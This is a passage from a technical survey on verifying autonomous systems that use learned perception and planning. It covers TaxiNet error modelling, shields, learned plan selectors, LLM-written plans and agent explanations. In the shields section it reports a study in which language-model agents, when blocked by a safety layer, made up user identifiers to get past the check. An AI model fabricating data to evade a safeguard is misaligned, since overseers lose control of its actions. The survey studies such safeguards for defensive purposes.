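Closed-loop verification models the network's errors, the controller and the machine's movement together. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied it to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A controller uses these estimates to steer.

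The team did not model the camera or the inside of the network. Instead, they did the following:

1. They divided the aircraft's position into five categories and its heading into three.
2. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading, and counted how often it gave each answer.
3. They turned the counts into probabilities and combined them with the controller and a simple model of how the aircraft moves. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.
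4. They used PRISM to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from its direction.

TaxiNet put the position in the right category for 62.39% of the images and the heading for 69.99%. Its answers for the heading were:

| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
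| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

TaxiNet's position estimates were least accurate where mistakes matter most. When the aircraft was far to the left, the estimate was correct in only 25% of images and put the aircraft on the centre line in 38%.

The controller consists of nine rules, such as "on the centre line and pointing left: turn right". They are as easy to read as an agent program, and each is sensible. The published probabilities make it possible to follow the first two decisions by hand, starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead:

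1. With a probability of 27%, TaxiNet's errors cause the controller to turn right. The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right.
2. It should turn left. With a probability of 3.7%, the controller turns right again, nearly always because TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is on the line and pointing left.
3. In this model a second right turn takes the aircraft past 35 degrees. The probability of this sequence is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

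The controller follows its rules correctly throughout. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, which took less than a tenth of a second for thirty steps. The absolute figures are a poor guide to a real aircraft, because the model is so coarse that one turn moves the aircraft by a whole category. The method is more useful for comparing designs.

One comparison tested a run-time guard, which rejects an image if the network's internal values match patterns that accompanied errors in earlier tests. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. On the rest, accuracy rose to 65.78% for position and 76% for heading, and the calculated probability of a violation fell.

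After a rejection, the system takes another image, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. The model assigns each image an independent 17.9% chance of rejection, so ten in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, about 3 in 100 million. But if glare caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next one too. If rejections were fully correlated, the system would give up 17.9% of the time. Păsăreanu and her co-authors state that they assume independent images from a fixed distribution, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future research.

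They also tried to calculate how uncertain the results were, given the limited number of images. Their tool could reach a horizon of only four steps within two hours, and only when they left out errors that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. Zero errors in 2,101 images is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 0.14%. In the one case where they could compare results with and without these errors, the difference was very small.

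Engineers can also use measured errors to design the controller. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, did this for a simulated robot that waits or proceeds depending on whether a network predicts a collision. When they instead designed the controller as if the network were always right, the controller's actual results usually differed from those they had calculated.

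In their data, the network raised a false alarm in 5% of harmless situations when its confidence was at least 80%, and in 50% when its confidence was lower. The proportion of real collision courses it missed differed less, at 7% and 11% respectively. A controller that trusts confident predictions would therefore wait needlessly much less often, but would still miss many collisions.

### Changing light and dependent errors

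A single error rate can hide two very different ones. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far during two stretches of 20 steps each, if it very probably starts on the centre line and pointing straight:

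| Lighting | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and much too low for a dark one. The pooled model in effect draws the lighting at random at every step, although real lighting usually persists from one step to the next. Modeling bright and dark conditions separately removes part of this same independence assumption.

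The same data show that accuracy alone does not determine whether the system is safe. In 765 dark images, the aircraft was left of the line and pointing straight, but TaxiNet placed it on the line and pointing left. Under the nine rules published earlier, the controller turns right in both situations, so the mistake does no harm. In 621 other dark images, TaxiNet classified a perfectly aligned aircraft as pointing left, which leads to a needless turn.

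Nobody knows in advance in what order bright and dark stretches will come. Watson and his co-authors therefore proved a compositional rule, which derives a result for the whole journey from results for its parts. Engineers choose a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be, such as "probably near the centre line". For each kind of stretch, they show that if the condition holds at the start, the probability of an error is at most ε, and the condition holds again at the end unless an error has occurred. The probability of an error in k stretches, in any order, is then at most

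1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

With ε = 1% and k = 100, this gives 63%, as it did for the runway, but here the figure is an upper bound that does not require the stretches to be independent. The model still treats every image within a stretch as a fresh draw.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) objects that methods like this often give no guarantee that accounts for the limited amount of data. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can provide one. Suppose engineers record 99 runs of a machine, note the largest perception error in each, and take the 95th smallest of these values. In a new run under the same conditions, the largest error has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding that value.

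Because the calculation treats each run as a single unit, errors within a run may depend on each other in any way. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use error bounds that hold for whole runs and compute every state the machine could reach if its errors stay within them. They calculate separate bounds for different regions of the machine's states, because a camera may blur at high speed and work well at low speed, and a single bound would be too loose. On a simulated car that has to climb a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this method predicted a narrower range of behaviour than an earlier one that varied the bounds over time.

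High confidence requires a lot of data. The basic method needs at least 999,999 recorded runs to give a finite bound that fails in at most one run in a million.

A different approach is to consider every image the camera could produce, however unlikely. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied it to a simulated car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from the image and another decides how hard to brake. A further network stands in for the camera and generates images for each distance. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and checked each cell against all the images this artificial camera can generate:

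| Images | Verified | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

These proofs need no error rate or assumption of independence, because they cover every sequence of images the artificial camera can generate. They also concern the actual distance to the obstacle rather than a belief about it. They are direct evidence that engineers can exhaustively verify a learned controller without readable reasons, at least when the machine's state consists of two numbers and the task is a single manoeuvre. The greyscale result took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

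The guarantees apply to the artificial camera and have not been proved for a real one. More accurate networks can also be harder to verify. In a comparison on colour images, the network with the best distance estimates was off by 0.17 metres on average, and the checker verified 10 cells in about ten hours. With a smaller network that was off by 0.38 metres, it verified 120 cells.

### When conditions change

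Every measured error rate reflects the conditions in which engineers collected the data, and those conditions can change. A new airport has different markings, a lens gets dirty, and the sun is lower in winter. The controller can also change the conditions by letting the aircraft drift, because the camera then takes more pictures from the edge of the taxiway, where TaxiNet is least accurate. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) note in *Making Embodied AI Reliable* that such changes can invalidate assumptions that later reasoning depends on.

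*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether a guarantee still applies. Engineers first give each error rate a range instead of a single value and verify the system for the worst values in those ranges. Before using the machine somewhere new, they collect fresh data there and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old ranges. A certifier then receives both the probability that a run is safe if the model applies and the confidence that the model applies.

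Peper and colleagues calculate this confidence separately for each state of the machine. They suggest the median as the overall figure, because states with little data would otherwise lower it. But those states are often the rare and dangerous ones, and the median can stay high even if the model is wrong for nearly half of all states. Their formal theorem uses a more conservative figure.

Engineers could also let the machine adapt. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) describes a system that measures the errors of an updated network and generates a new controller to match. This keeps the model up to date, but no certifier has examined the new controller.

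### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved forward to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

In its recall report to the US road safety regulator that November, Cruise stated that the software had wrongly characterised the collision as a side impact and therefore commanded the car to pull over out of traffic, when the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that a side camera had captured the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs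 but neither classified nor tracked them.

The published findings do not describe Cruise's software as a BDI agent. But a programmer could write the behaviour they describe as two plans:

```
+collision : {B side_impact}  ← +!pull_over
+collision : {~B side_impact} ← +!stay_stopped
```

A model checker would confirm that this agent pulls over after every collision it believes to be a side impact. On 2 October, the agent would have done what the proof guaranteed. An investigator with a log of the agent's beliefs could trace the movement to the plan for pulling over, the plan to the belief "side impact", and the belief to the component that produced it. The log would help engineers correct the fault afterwards, but it would not have stopped the car.

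Measured error rates would probably not have given much warning either. To calculate the risk, engineers would have needed many recordings of a person lying under or against the car after a collision, and such recordings are very rare. If the test data contain none, engineers have no error rate to put into the model.

A reviewer who read the plan for pulling over could notice, before an accident, that it doesn't require the agent to believe that the space around and under the car is clear. A programmer could add that condition, like the clearance an aircraft needs before taxiing. Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they stay stationary after certain collisions. But a car that stops in a traffic lane after every minor scrape may cause another collision.

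## When learning chooses or writes the plans

If Cruise's software had been the two-plan agent sketched above, people would have written its plans, and the fault would have been in a belief. Designers can also let a trained component pick one of the agent's plans or write a new one. The model checker has usually finished before this component exists, or at least before its latest round of training, so a certifier needs to know which of the earlier proofs still apply.

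### Where learning can enter a decision

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a hospital, and its agent program has passed a model check. Learning could enter the robot's decisions in four places:

| Place | Example | Does the earlier proof survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A trained model decides which parcel comes next | Yes, if the checker let these goals arrive at any time and in any order |
| Choice among plans | A trained model picks the lift or the ramp | Yes, if the checker tried every plan that applied |
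| Content of plans | A language model writes a plan for a blocked corridor | No, the changed program needs a new check |
| Execution of actions | A neural network steers the wheels | Yes for what the agent chooses, if the checker allowed for every result the network can produce |

The condition on goals matters because an agent can fail when a new goal arrives in the middle of another task. The satellite agent failed when an order to change position arrived during a repair, and a trained model might issue such orders far more often than a human operator would.

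If a neural network moved the rescue robot's legs, the proof that the robot comes to believe it has visited every square would still hold, but engineers would need new tests of the legs before concluding that the robot finds the survivor.

Agiollo and Omicini sorted 98 papers on learning in BDI and similar agents by the part of the agent that learns. None used learning to generate the options from which an agent forms its intentions, three used it to filter intentions, and five used it in acting. Planning accounted for 62, of which 51 generated new plans. Most of this research therefore concerns the one place where an earlier proof no longer applies. Few of the systems write plans in a formal language that a checker could read, and Agiollo and Omicini describe verification of generated plans as underdeveloped. Their counts include many language-model systems whose designers never called them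 BDI agents.

One system in their survey avoids the problem by using a trained decision tree only as an adviser. The agent stores the tree's recommendation as a belief and decides whether to follow it or to rely on knowledge written down by experts. A model checker can treat the recommendation as another percept. If it tries every possible recommendation at every moment, the proof holds however bad the advice is.

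### A proof that covers every learned selector

A learned selector is a trained component that replaces the interpreter's default rule for choosing among applicable plans. Under certain conditions, a proof written before the selector existed still covers it.

Call one complete execution of the agent a run. Let R be the set of runs that are possible if the agent may pick any applicable plan at every choice. Let R_s be the set of runs that are possible with a particular selector s. The argument has three steps:

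1. The selector always picks a plan that applies, so every run in R_s is also in R. In symbols, R_s ⊆ R.
2. A model checker has proved that the property φ holds in every run in R.
3. Therefore φ holds in every run in R_s.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) likewise define a system as satisfying a specification when everything it can do lies within the set of allowed behaviours. The argument does not depend on how the selector works, so the selector may be a very large neural network, use camera images that the agent has no beliefs about, or choose at random. Engineers can also retrain it every night without repeating the proof.

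The robot that must stop for obstacles shows how to write a program that benefits from this result. Its two plans might look like this:

```
+!drive : {B obstacle} ← stop
+!drive : {B path}     ← follow_path
```

Both plans apply when the agent believes there is an obstacle and a path, so the proof fails if the selector may choose either one, even though a well-trained selector might always stop. The programmer can fix this by adding `~B obstacle` to the guard of the second plan. Then only `stop` applies when the agent believes there is an obstacle, and the property holds with any selector. The safety rule is now in a guard, where a reviewer can read it, and no longer depends on the order of the plans.

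Leaving the choice open increases the computation needed for the check. If three plans apply at each of ten decisions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices instead of one, although the checker can merge sequences that lead to the same state.

Several successful systems already limit learning in this way. Alshiekh and colleagues describe earlier work that starts from a strategy with several provably correct actions in each situation and uses reinforcement learning to find the most efficient one. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) points to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo, a neural network proposes moves and the rules of the game limit which moves are possible, so the program cannot play an illegal move even if the network is badly trained.

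Chiatti and colleagues also note that AlphaGo cannot explain why a particular move is promising. A learned selector has the same limitation. The safety proof still holds, and an investigator can read in the guard why the robot was permitted to take the ramp, but not why the selector chose the ramp over the lift.

### When the earlier proof does not carry over

An ordinary AJPF proof may cover only Gwendolen's default choice, the first applicable plan. If the programmer listed `stop` first in the original obstacle program, AJPF would approve the program, but a learned selector could still choose `follow_path`. Before relying on the result, engineers have to replace the default with a choice whose options the checker explores in full, then run the check again.

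Some proofs also assume fair selection, meaning that a plan that keeps applying will eventually be chosen. Suppose the rescue robot has an extra plan, which always applies, for testing its sensors. If any applicable plan may be chosen, the checker finds a run in which the robot tests its sensors for ever and never searches the squares. Engineers might exclude such runs by assuming fairness, but a selector that was rewarded for accurate sensors during training could produce such a run. A guard that allows at most three tests in a row would remove the need for the assumption. Properties that forbid something, such as driving on when there is an obstacle, normally hold without the fairness assumption.

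A selector may also fail to pick a plan, either because all its scores fall below a threshold or because it is still calculating when the car reaches the pedestrian. The argument does not cover these runs, because it assumes that the selector always picks an applicable plan. A proof that the agent never accelerates towards a pedestrian may still hold, since an agent that does nothing does not accelerate, but a proof that it eventually brakes does not hold. Programmers can solve this with a few lines of ordinary code that choose the first applicable plan if the selector gives no answer in time.

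New plans and new effects of old actions both create runs that the checker never explored. For example, a retrained wheel controller sometimes stops between two squares, a position that the environment model doesn't include. A selector that can add beliefs as well as choose plans causes the same problem.

Finally, the argument applies only to properties that hold in every run. Engineers may have checked that the rescue robot is able to leave the area, which requires only one run in which it does. A learned selector might never choose that run. The robot would still satisfy the rule about when it may leave, because it never left. Engineers therefore still need to test whether a selector is useful, even when the proof shows that it is safe.

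### Shields

A guard checks only the agent's present beliefs, so a programmer has to work out which situations will lead to trouble later. A shield does this automatically. The shield permits an action only if the machine can still follow a safety rule afterwards, whatever the environment does. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the rule and a model of the environment.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with a drone that flies among buildings in a south-west wind. A smaller version fits on this grid, where # marks a building:

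```
C   .   .   .   .
B   .   .   .   #
A   .   .   .   #
    1   2   3   4
```

At each step the drone flies one cell north or one cell east, but the wind may turn either move into a diagonal one, to the north-east. The flight ends when the drone reaches row C. Engineers compute the shield by working backwards from the collisions:

1. Mark the building cells, 4A and 4B, as unsafe.
2. Look for cells where, whichever action the drone chooses, the wind can push it into a marked cell. In 3A, flying north may end in 4B, and flying east ends in 4A or 4B. Mark 3A as dangerous.
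3. Repeat until there is nothing to add. From 2A, flying north leads only to 2B or 3B, which are both unmarked, so 2A remains safe. The other cells do too.
4. In each safe cell, permit only the actions that cannot lead to a marked cell.

| Cell | North can lead to | East can lead to | The shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1B, 2B | 2A, 2B | both |
| 2A | 2B, 3B | 3A, 3B | north |
| 1B | 1C, 2C | 2B, 2C | both |
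| 2B | 2C, 3C | 3B, 3C | both |
| 3B | 3C, 4C | 4B, 4C | north |

In 2A the shield blocks flying east, although that move cannot hit a building, because it could take the drone to 3A, where no action is safe.

Every safe cell has at least one permitted action, because otherwise step 2 would have marked it. The shield therefore never blocks every action, as Alshiekh and colleagues prove for shields in general. But if the flight starts in 3A, no shield exists, and engineers can only weaken the safety rule.

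A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. The argument about runs applies in both cases, because every run the shield permits keeps the rule, and the learner can produce only some of those runs. This also holds during training, when the learner tries actions whose results it does not yet know.

Shields can also enforce rules about time. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Water flows in at up to two litres a second, so opening the valve can add six litres before it may close again. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

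#### Dependence on the model

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the environment is. If a gust can carry the drone two cells east as it flies north, the shield permits a move north from 2A that may take the drone into the building at 4B. The shield also needs the drone's current cell as an input, which may depend on learned perception.

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, once the machine observes an event that the model rules out, the shield permits every action from then on. The shield is only required to work when the world fits the model, so such an event counts as a win for the shield. A certifier should therefore ask how the machine detects such an event and what it does next (the drone could land, for example).

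#### The cost in performance

A shield with an absolute guarantee forbids any route on which a gust could cause a crash, however rare the gust. Suppose the wind diverts one move in a hundred. Flying east from 2A and then north would hit the building about 1% of the time, so the shield forbids this route even if it saves a lot of time. If the model includes gusts that can reach every cell, no shield may exist.

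Engineers can instead accept a small risk over a limited number of steps, but they have to combine the risks correctly. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, one action is harmless, another has a 10% chance of disaster, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10%. A shield might check at each step only whether the risk from that step onward can stay within the limit. It would then permit the risky action every time, since the learner could always behave harmlessly afterwards. A learner that took the risky action four times would face a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. To enforce the limit, the shield has to keep track of the risks already taken.

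Shields can also slow learning by preventing the learner from exploring, and they take a lot of computation. The best methods can handle models with billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that real applications may need far larger ones.

Blocking an agent's actions can especially hurt its performance if it responds badly to being blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety in agents built on language models. In one of these studies, a safety layer blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, the agents made up user identifiers to get past the check, and then got stuck. The study used two fairly small models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

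Another system in the review, Agent-C, makes the model generate a permitted action instead of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Enforcing rules therefore does not always reduce performance. The effect depends partly on whether the agent can find a permitted way to continue.

### Agents that repair their own plans

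Selectors and shields leave the plans as they are. That is not enough for a machine whose abilities change, such as a rover with a worn wheel. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose an agent that changes its plans and has them verified again. It would work as follows:

1. The agent keeps a self-model that describes what each action requires and what it should achieve, including limits on time and energy.
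2. A monitor compares what an action achieves with its description. After an isolated failure, the agent tries again. After repeated failures, it stops relying on the description.
3. The agent looks for a replacement among its existing actions. If that does not work, a learning algorithm produces a new description from experience.
4. An automated planner uses the replacement to patch the plan.
5. AJPF checks the patched program before the agent uses it.

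In one example, a Mars rover has to collect a rock sample, but its route is blocked. The planner finds a longer route, and the agent records how much time and energy the move now takes.

The proposal is a research plan with no implementation or results. Stringer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly verify the learning algorithms, and that their system may be unsuitable where learning from failure is dangerous. For a drone, they consider a controlled stop safer than an attempt to recover. Verification time is another obstacle, since one check of the VEC123 aircraft agent took almost two hours. A parked rover could wait that long, but an aircraft in flight could not.

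A new check also relies on what the agent has learned. If the rover wrongly concludes from three attempts that crossing a patch of sand takes 20 minutes, AJPF cannot detect the mistake, because it does not measure time. If the wheel can now get stuck, someone or something has to add that outcome to the environment model, or the new proof will not cover it.

Stringer and colleagues suggest that a full recheck may be unnecessary when a learned action fully or partly achieves what the old one did, but they leave the exact conditions to future work. The argument about runs provides one condition. If the checker already allowed every result of the new action as a result of the old one, and the plans are otherwise unchanged, there are no new runs and the old proof holds. Partly achieving the old result is not enough. If the old action left the rover either at its starting point or at its destination,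 and the new one can leave it halfway, the rover may reach a state that the checker never explored.

### Plans written by language models

Language models can write a plan in seconds for a situation no programmer foresaw, so several groups have tried to combine them with model checkers. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested whether such a combination can tell valid plans from invalid ones. They took plans in ordinary English from PlanBench, a standard set of planning problems. A language model translated each plan into a formal model of states and actions, and its goal into a temporal formula. The model checker NuSMV then tested whether the plan reached the goal. For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans directly:

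| Language model | Who gives the verdict | Accuracy | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model checker | 52.06% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o | Language model | 80.37% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Model checker | 95.89% | 6.87% |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 99.59% | 0% |

The accuracy figures exclude plans whose translation was so faulty that the checker gave no verdict. If these plans count as errors, accuracy with the model checker falls to about 89% for GPT-5 and 34% for GPT-4o.

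Both language models did better without the model checker. NuSMV applies fixed rules, so nearly all the extra errors probably come from the translations it received. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that translation is getting better quickly, and both models are now old. Still, the experiment gives no evidence that adding a model checker makes the verdicts more accurate. The advantage of adding one is that a person can inspect the formal model and the formula.

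The task was also much easier than checking an agent program. Each plan is a fixed list of actions with one starting situation, so the model checker has little to explore.

#### Errors in the plan and errors in the translation

When a model checker approves a plan, the plan may be good or the translation may be bad. An example from Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, shows the difference. A family counsellor has to escort three people, P2, P3 and P4, one at a time from a waiting room to a counselling room. P3 must never be left alone with either of the others. Three different errors are possible:

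- **The plan is wrong.** The counsellor takes P4 first and leaves P2 alone with P3. A correct translation exposes this error.
- **The translation of the plan is wrong.** The plan says to take P4 first, but the formal model has the counsellor take P3. The checker approves a plan that nobody will carry out.
- **The translation of the rule is wrong.** The formula permits P2 and P3 to be alone together, so the checker approves the bad plan.

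Lee and colleagues' printed formula for this rule appears to contain an error of the last kind. It forbids certain combinations of people in the waiting room "until" a condition about people being in the waiting room is met. Everyone starts there, so the condition is met immediately and the formula permits anything afterwards. This may be only a slip in the printed example, but a checker given this formula would approve every plan.

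Lee and colleagues built VeriPlan, which has the user help catch such errors. GPT-4 writes a plan, extracts rules from the user's request and translates them into temporal logic. The system then translates the rules back into English, and the user confirms or corrects them. The model checkers PRISM and Storm test the plan against these rules, and GPT-4 uses any violations they find to revise it, for up to three rounds.

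Twelve people tried the complete system and three reduced versions of it. On seven-point scales, they rated the complete system significantly higher than the language model alone for performance (p = 0.0013), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010), but not for ease of use. These ratings are opinions about the plans, and the study did not report how many plans were correct.

In the version where people could not check and correct the rules, five of the twelve gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules. One explained that they would have to double-check every solution anyway. People can evidently notice some mistranslations. But users of the complete system confirm an English sentence, not the formula. If the language model translates a faulty formula back into the sentence the user had in mind, the user will approve the faulty formula.

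VeriPlan also lets users decide how strictly to apply each rule. The checker tests only a sample of the rules, and a less strict rule is less likely to be in it. This is reasonable for a preference, such as one for morning meetings, but one participant chose 70% for the rule that nobody may travel without the counsellor. If a safety rule is set below 100%, the checker may approve a plan without testing it against that rule.

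The review by Dantas and colleagues reports that, on one benchmark, 96.1% of the planning problems GPT-4o translated into a formal language were well formed, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original description. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. Newer models may do much better, but the distinction between well-formed and correct translations remains important because the automatic checks that detect badly formed formulas don't detect well-formed ones with the wrong meaning.

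Engineers can remove one of the two translations by having the language model write plans directly in an agent language such as Gwendolen. AJPF then checks the same text the agent will run. The safety rules still need formulas, but these rarely change, so experts can write them once and test them on plans known to be bad. For instance, a correct formula for the counsellor's rule must reject the plan that takes P4 first.

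#### How long a plan can be

According to Dantas and colleagues, existing systems for verifying language-model agents handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the 38 studies they reviewed applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software projects, which can take hundreds of actions. AgentProof, one of the tools reviewed, can check a workflow with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, and it found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows. But it needs the complete workflow in advance, while most agents decide their next steps as they go.

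The review's first search missed ten suitable studies that a repeat search found. The review also gives the evidence for seven of its nine main claims the lowest possible grade, usually because the claim rests on a single study in a narrow field. Its finding about scale therefore applies only to the studies it collected, and a larger system may already exist.

For long tasks, engineers can have the language model set goals instead of writing plans. In the hospital, the model could break a day's work into goals, such as delivering a parcel or recharging, and pass them to the verified agent one by one. If the checker verified the agent with these goals arriving in any order and at any time, the proof covers the whole day, however many goals there are. But the robot can use only plans that people wrote beforehand, so if a corridor is blocked and no plan fits, it has to stop and ask for help.

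## Experiments on explanations from agents and language models

When the hospital robot stops at a blocked corridor and asks for help, a nurse may want to know why it did not take the lift. A certifier would want the answer to be faithful, meaning that it gives the real reason for the decision. The answer should also help the nurse judge whether the robot is working properly. A printout of the whole agent program and its log would not help with that, although it contains the real reason. A short answer such as "The lift was out of order" is easy to understand but may be made up.

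### Building an explanation from goals and plans

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2021), in *Why Bad Coffee?*, describe an algorithm that generates explanations from a BDI agent's goals and plans. In their example the agent is Jo, an academic visiting another university, who wants coffee. Jo's program forms a tree. The goal of getting coffee is at the top, with three options below it, and each option leads to a sequence of actions:

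| Option | Available if | Actions | Coffee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Get a card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | Bad | None |
| Office | Jo's colleague Ann is in her office | Go to the office, get a coffee pod, get coffee | Good | None |
| Shop | Jo has money | Go to the shop, pay, get coffee | Very good | High |

The program also contains preferences among the options, based on quality, cost and distance. Winikoff and colleagues call these "valuings", a term from Bertram Malle's research on how people explain their own behaviour. Malle found that people give beliefs, desires and valuings as their reasons.

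Suppose that Jo has money and could get a staff card, but Ann is out. Jo goes to the shop, and somebody asks why. The algorithm uses the tree and the trace, which is the record of the actions Jo performed:

1. It checks that going to the shop is in the trace. If not, the question makes no sense.
2. It finds the choice that led to the action and reports the condition of the selected option: Jo had money.
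3. It reports why other options were unavailable: Ann was not in her office.
4. It compares the selected option with any others that were available: Jo preferred the shop to the kitchen.
5. It adds the goal that the action served (getting coffee from the shop) and any later action that depended on it (Jo could get coffee there only after arriving).
6. It adds any option that Jo tried without success. If Ann had left for a meeting just before Jo reached her office, the explanation would mention the failed attempt to get office coffee.

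This explanation is faithful by construction because the algorithm takes its reasons from the same conditions and preferences the program uses to choose. If Jo had no money, the program could not have selected the shop.

The guarantee holds only if the interpreter chooses plans by preference. If an engineer attached this algorithm to an agent that takes the first applicable plan, as Gwendolen does by default, "I prefer the shop" would be a false reason for the choice, even when the preferred plan happened to come first.

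A reason may also be true but have made no difference to the decision. If Jo would have chosen the shop even with Ann in her office, Ann's absence did not affect the choice, but step 3 still reports it. Winikoff and colleagues have a further stage that filters the reasons, which could remove such cases.

An explanation can also leave out the main reason against a choice. In one example, quality and price matter equally, distance matters less, and Jo starts near the shop. The algorithm explains that the shop has better quality and is closer, but does not mention that it is the only option that costs money.

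A faithful explanation may report a false belief. For example, the two-plan agent based on the Cruise collision would do this if it gave "side impact" as its reason for pulling over.

### Questions about what the agent did not do

The nurse asked why the robot did one thing rather than another. In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari (2026) answer questions like this for agents written in AgentSpeak, using the plans' triggers and guards and a trace of the execution. For the hospital robot, the answer might be that the plan for the lift requires the belief "lift working", which the robot did not have.

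Even when an agent's program is readable, a person may not find it easy to work out alone why the agent acted as it did. Dennis and Oren (2022), in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*, acknowledge that the root cause of a BDI agent's action is often difficult to understand. In their method, the person and the agent each have a version of the beliefs, plans and events behind the action, and they reveal these to each other step by step. The nurse might discover that she and the robot agree about the plans but that only she knows the lift was repaired an hour ago.

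*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a way to ask an agent about actions it has not yet faced. In its example, a rover patrols a store of radioactive waste, and an inspector asks why it can't go to a certain waypoint, which is too close to a storage drum. The explanation component instructs the agent to go there as a dry run, then reports what prevents it from selecting the plan. An inspector could use such questions to test safety rules before the software controls a real robot. However, each dry run covers only one set of beliefs, while a model checker covers every set that its environment model can produce. The authors have also not yet implemented the architecture.

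### Experiments with human readers

Winikoff and colleagues tested their explanations on 109 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read about the coffee example and one of three things Jo might have done, then ranked five explanations:

| Contents | Example |
|---|---|
| Preference and beliefs | "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money" |
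| General preference | "This is the best possible coffee available" |
| Specific preference | "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop" |
| Beliefs | "I've no money; Ann was in her room" |
| Goal and beliefs | "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room" |

People ranked the explanation that gave a preference and beliefs, and the one that gave only a specific preference, above the other three. Two of the three groups liked the first better than the second. The explanation that gave a goal and beliefs, which follows a method Maaike Harbers had proposed, did worse than both.

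Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used a different story, in which a phone assistant called SAM buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home, and the surprised user asks why. The participants, recruited in business lectures, by email to students and through social media, ranked five explanations and rated how believable, acceptable and comprehensible each one was. The explanation they liked best combined beliefs with a preference: no bicycle was available, money was available, and the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the user.

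From the rankings, Winikoff and Sidorenko estimated how each element changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation:

| Element | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Preference | 11.0 |
| Belief | 2.3 |
| Goal | 1.7 |
| Link to a later action ("I needed to buy a ticket in order to …") | 0.31 |

The longest explanation contained everything in the favourite plus a goal and a link. Its odds against the favourite were therefore about 1.7 × 0.31 = 0.54, so people would choose it about 35% of the time. No other explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked the explanation's length rather than the link.

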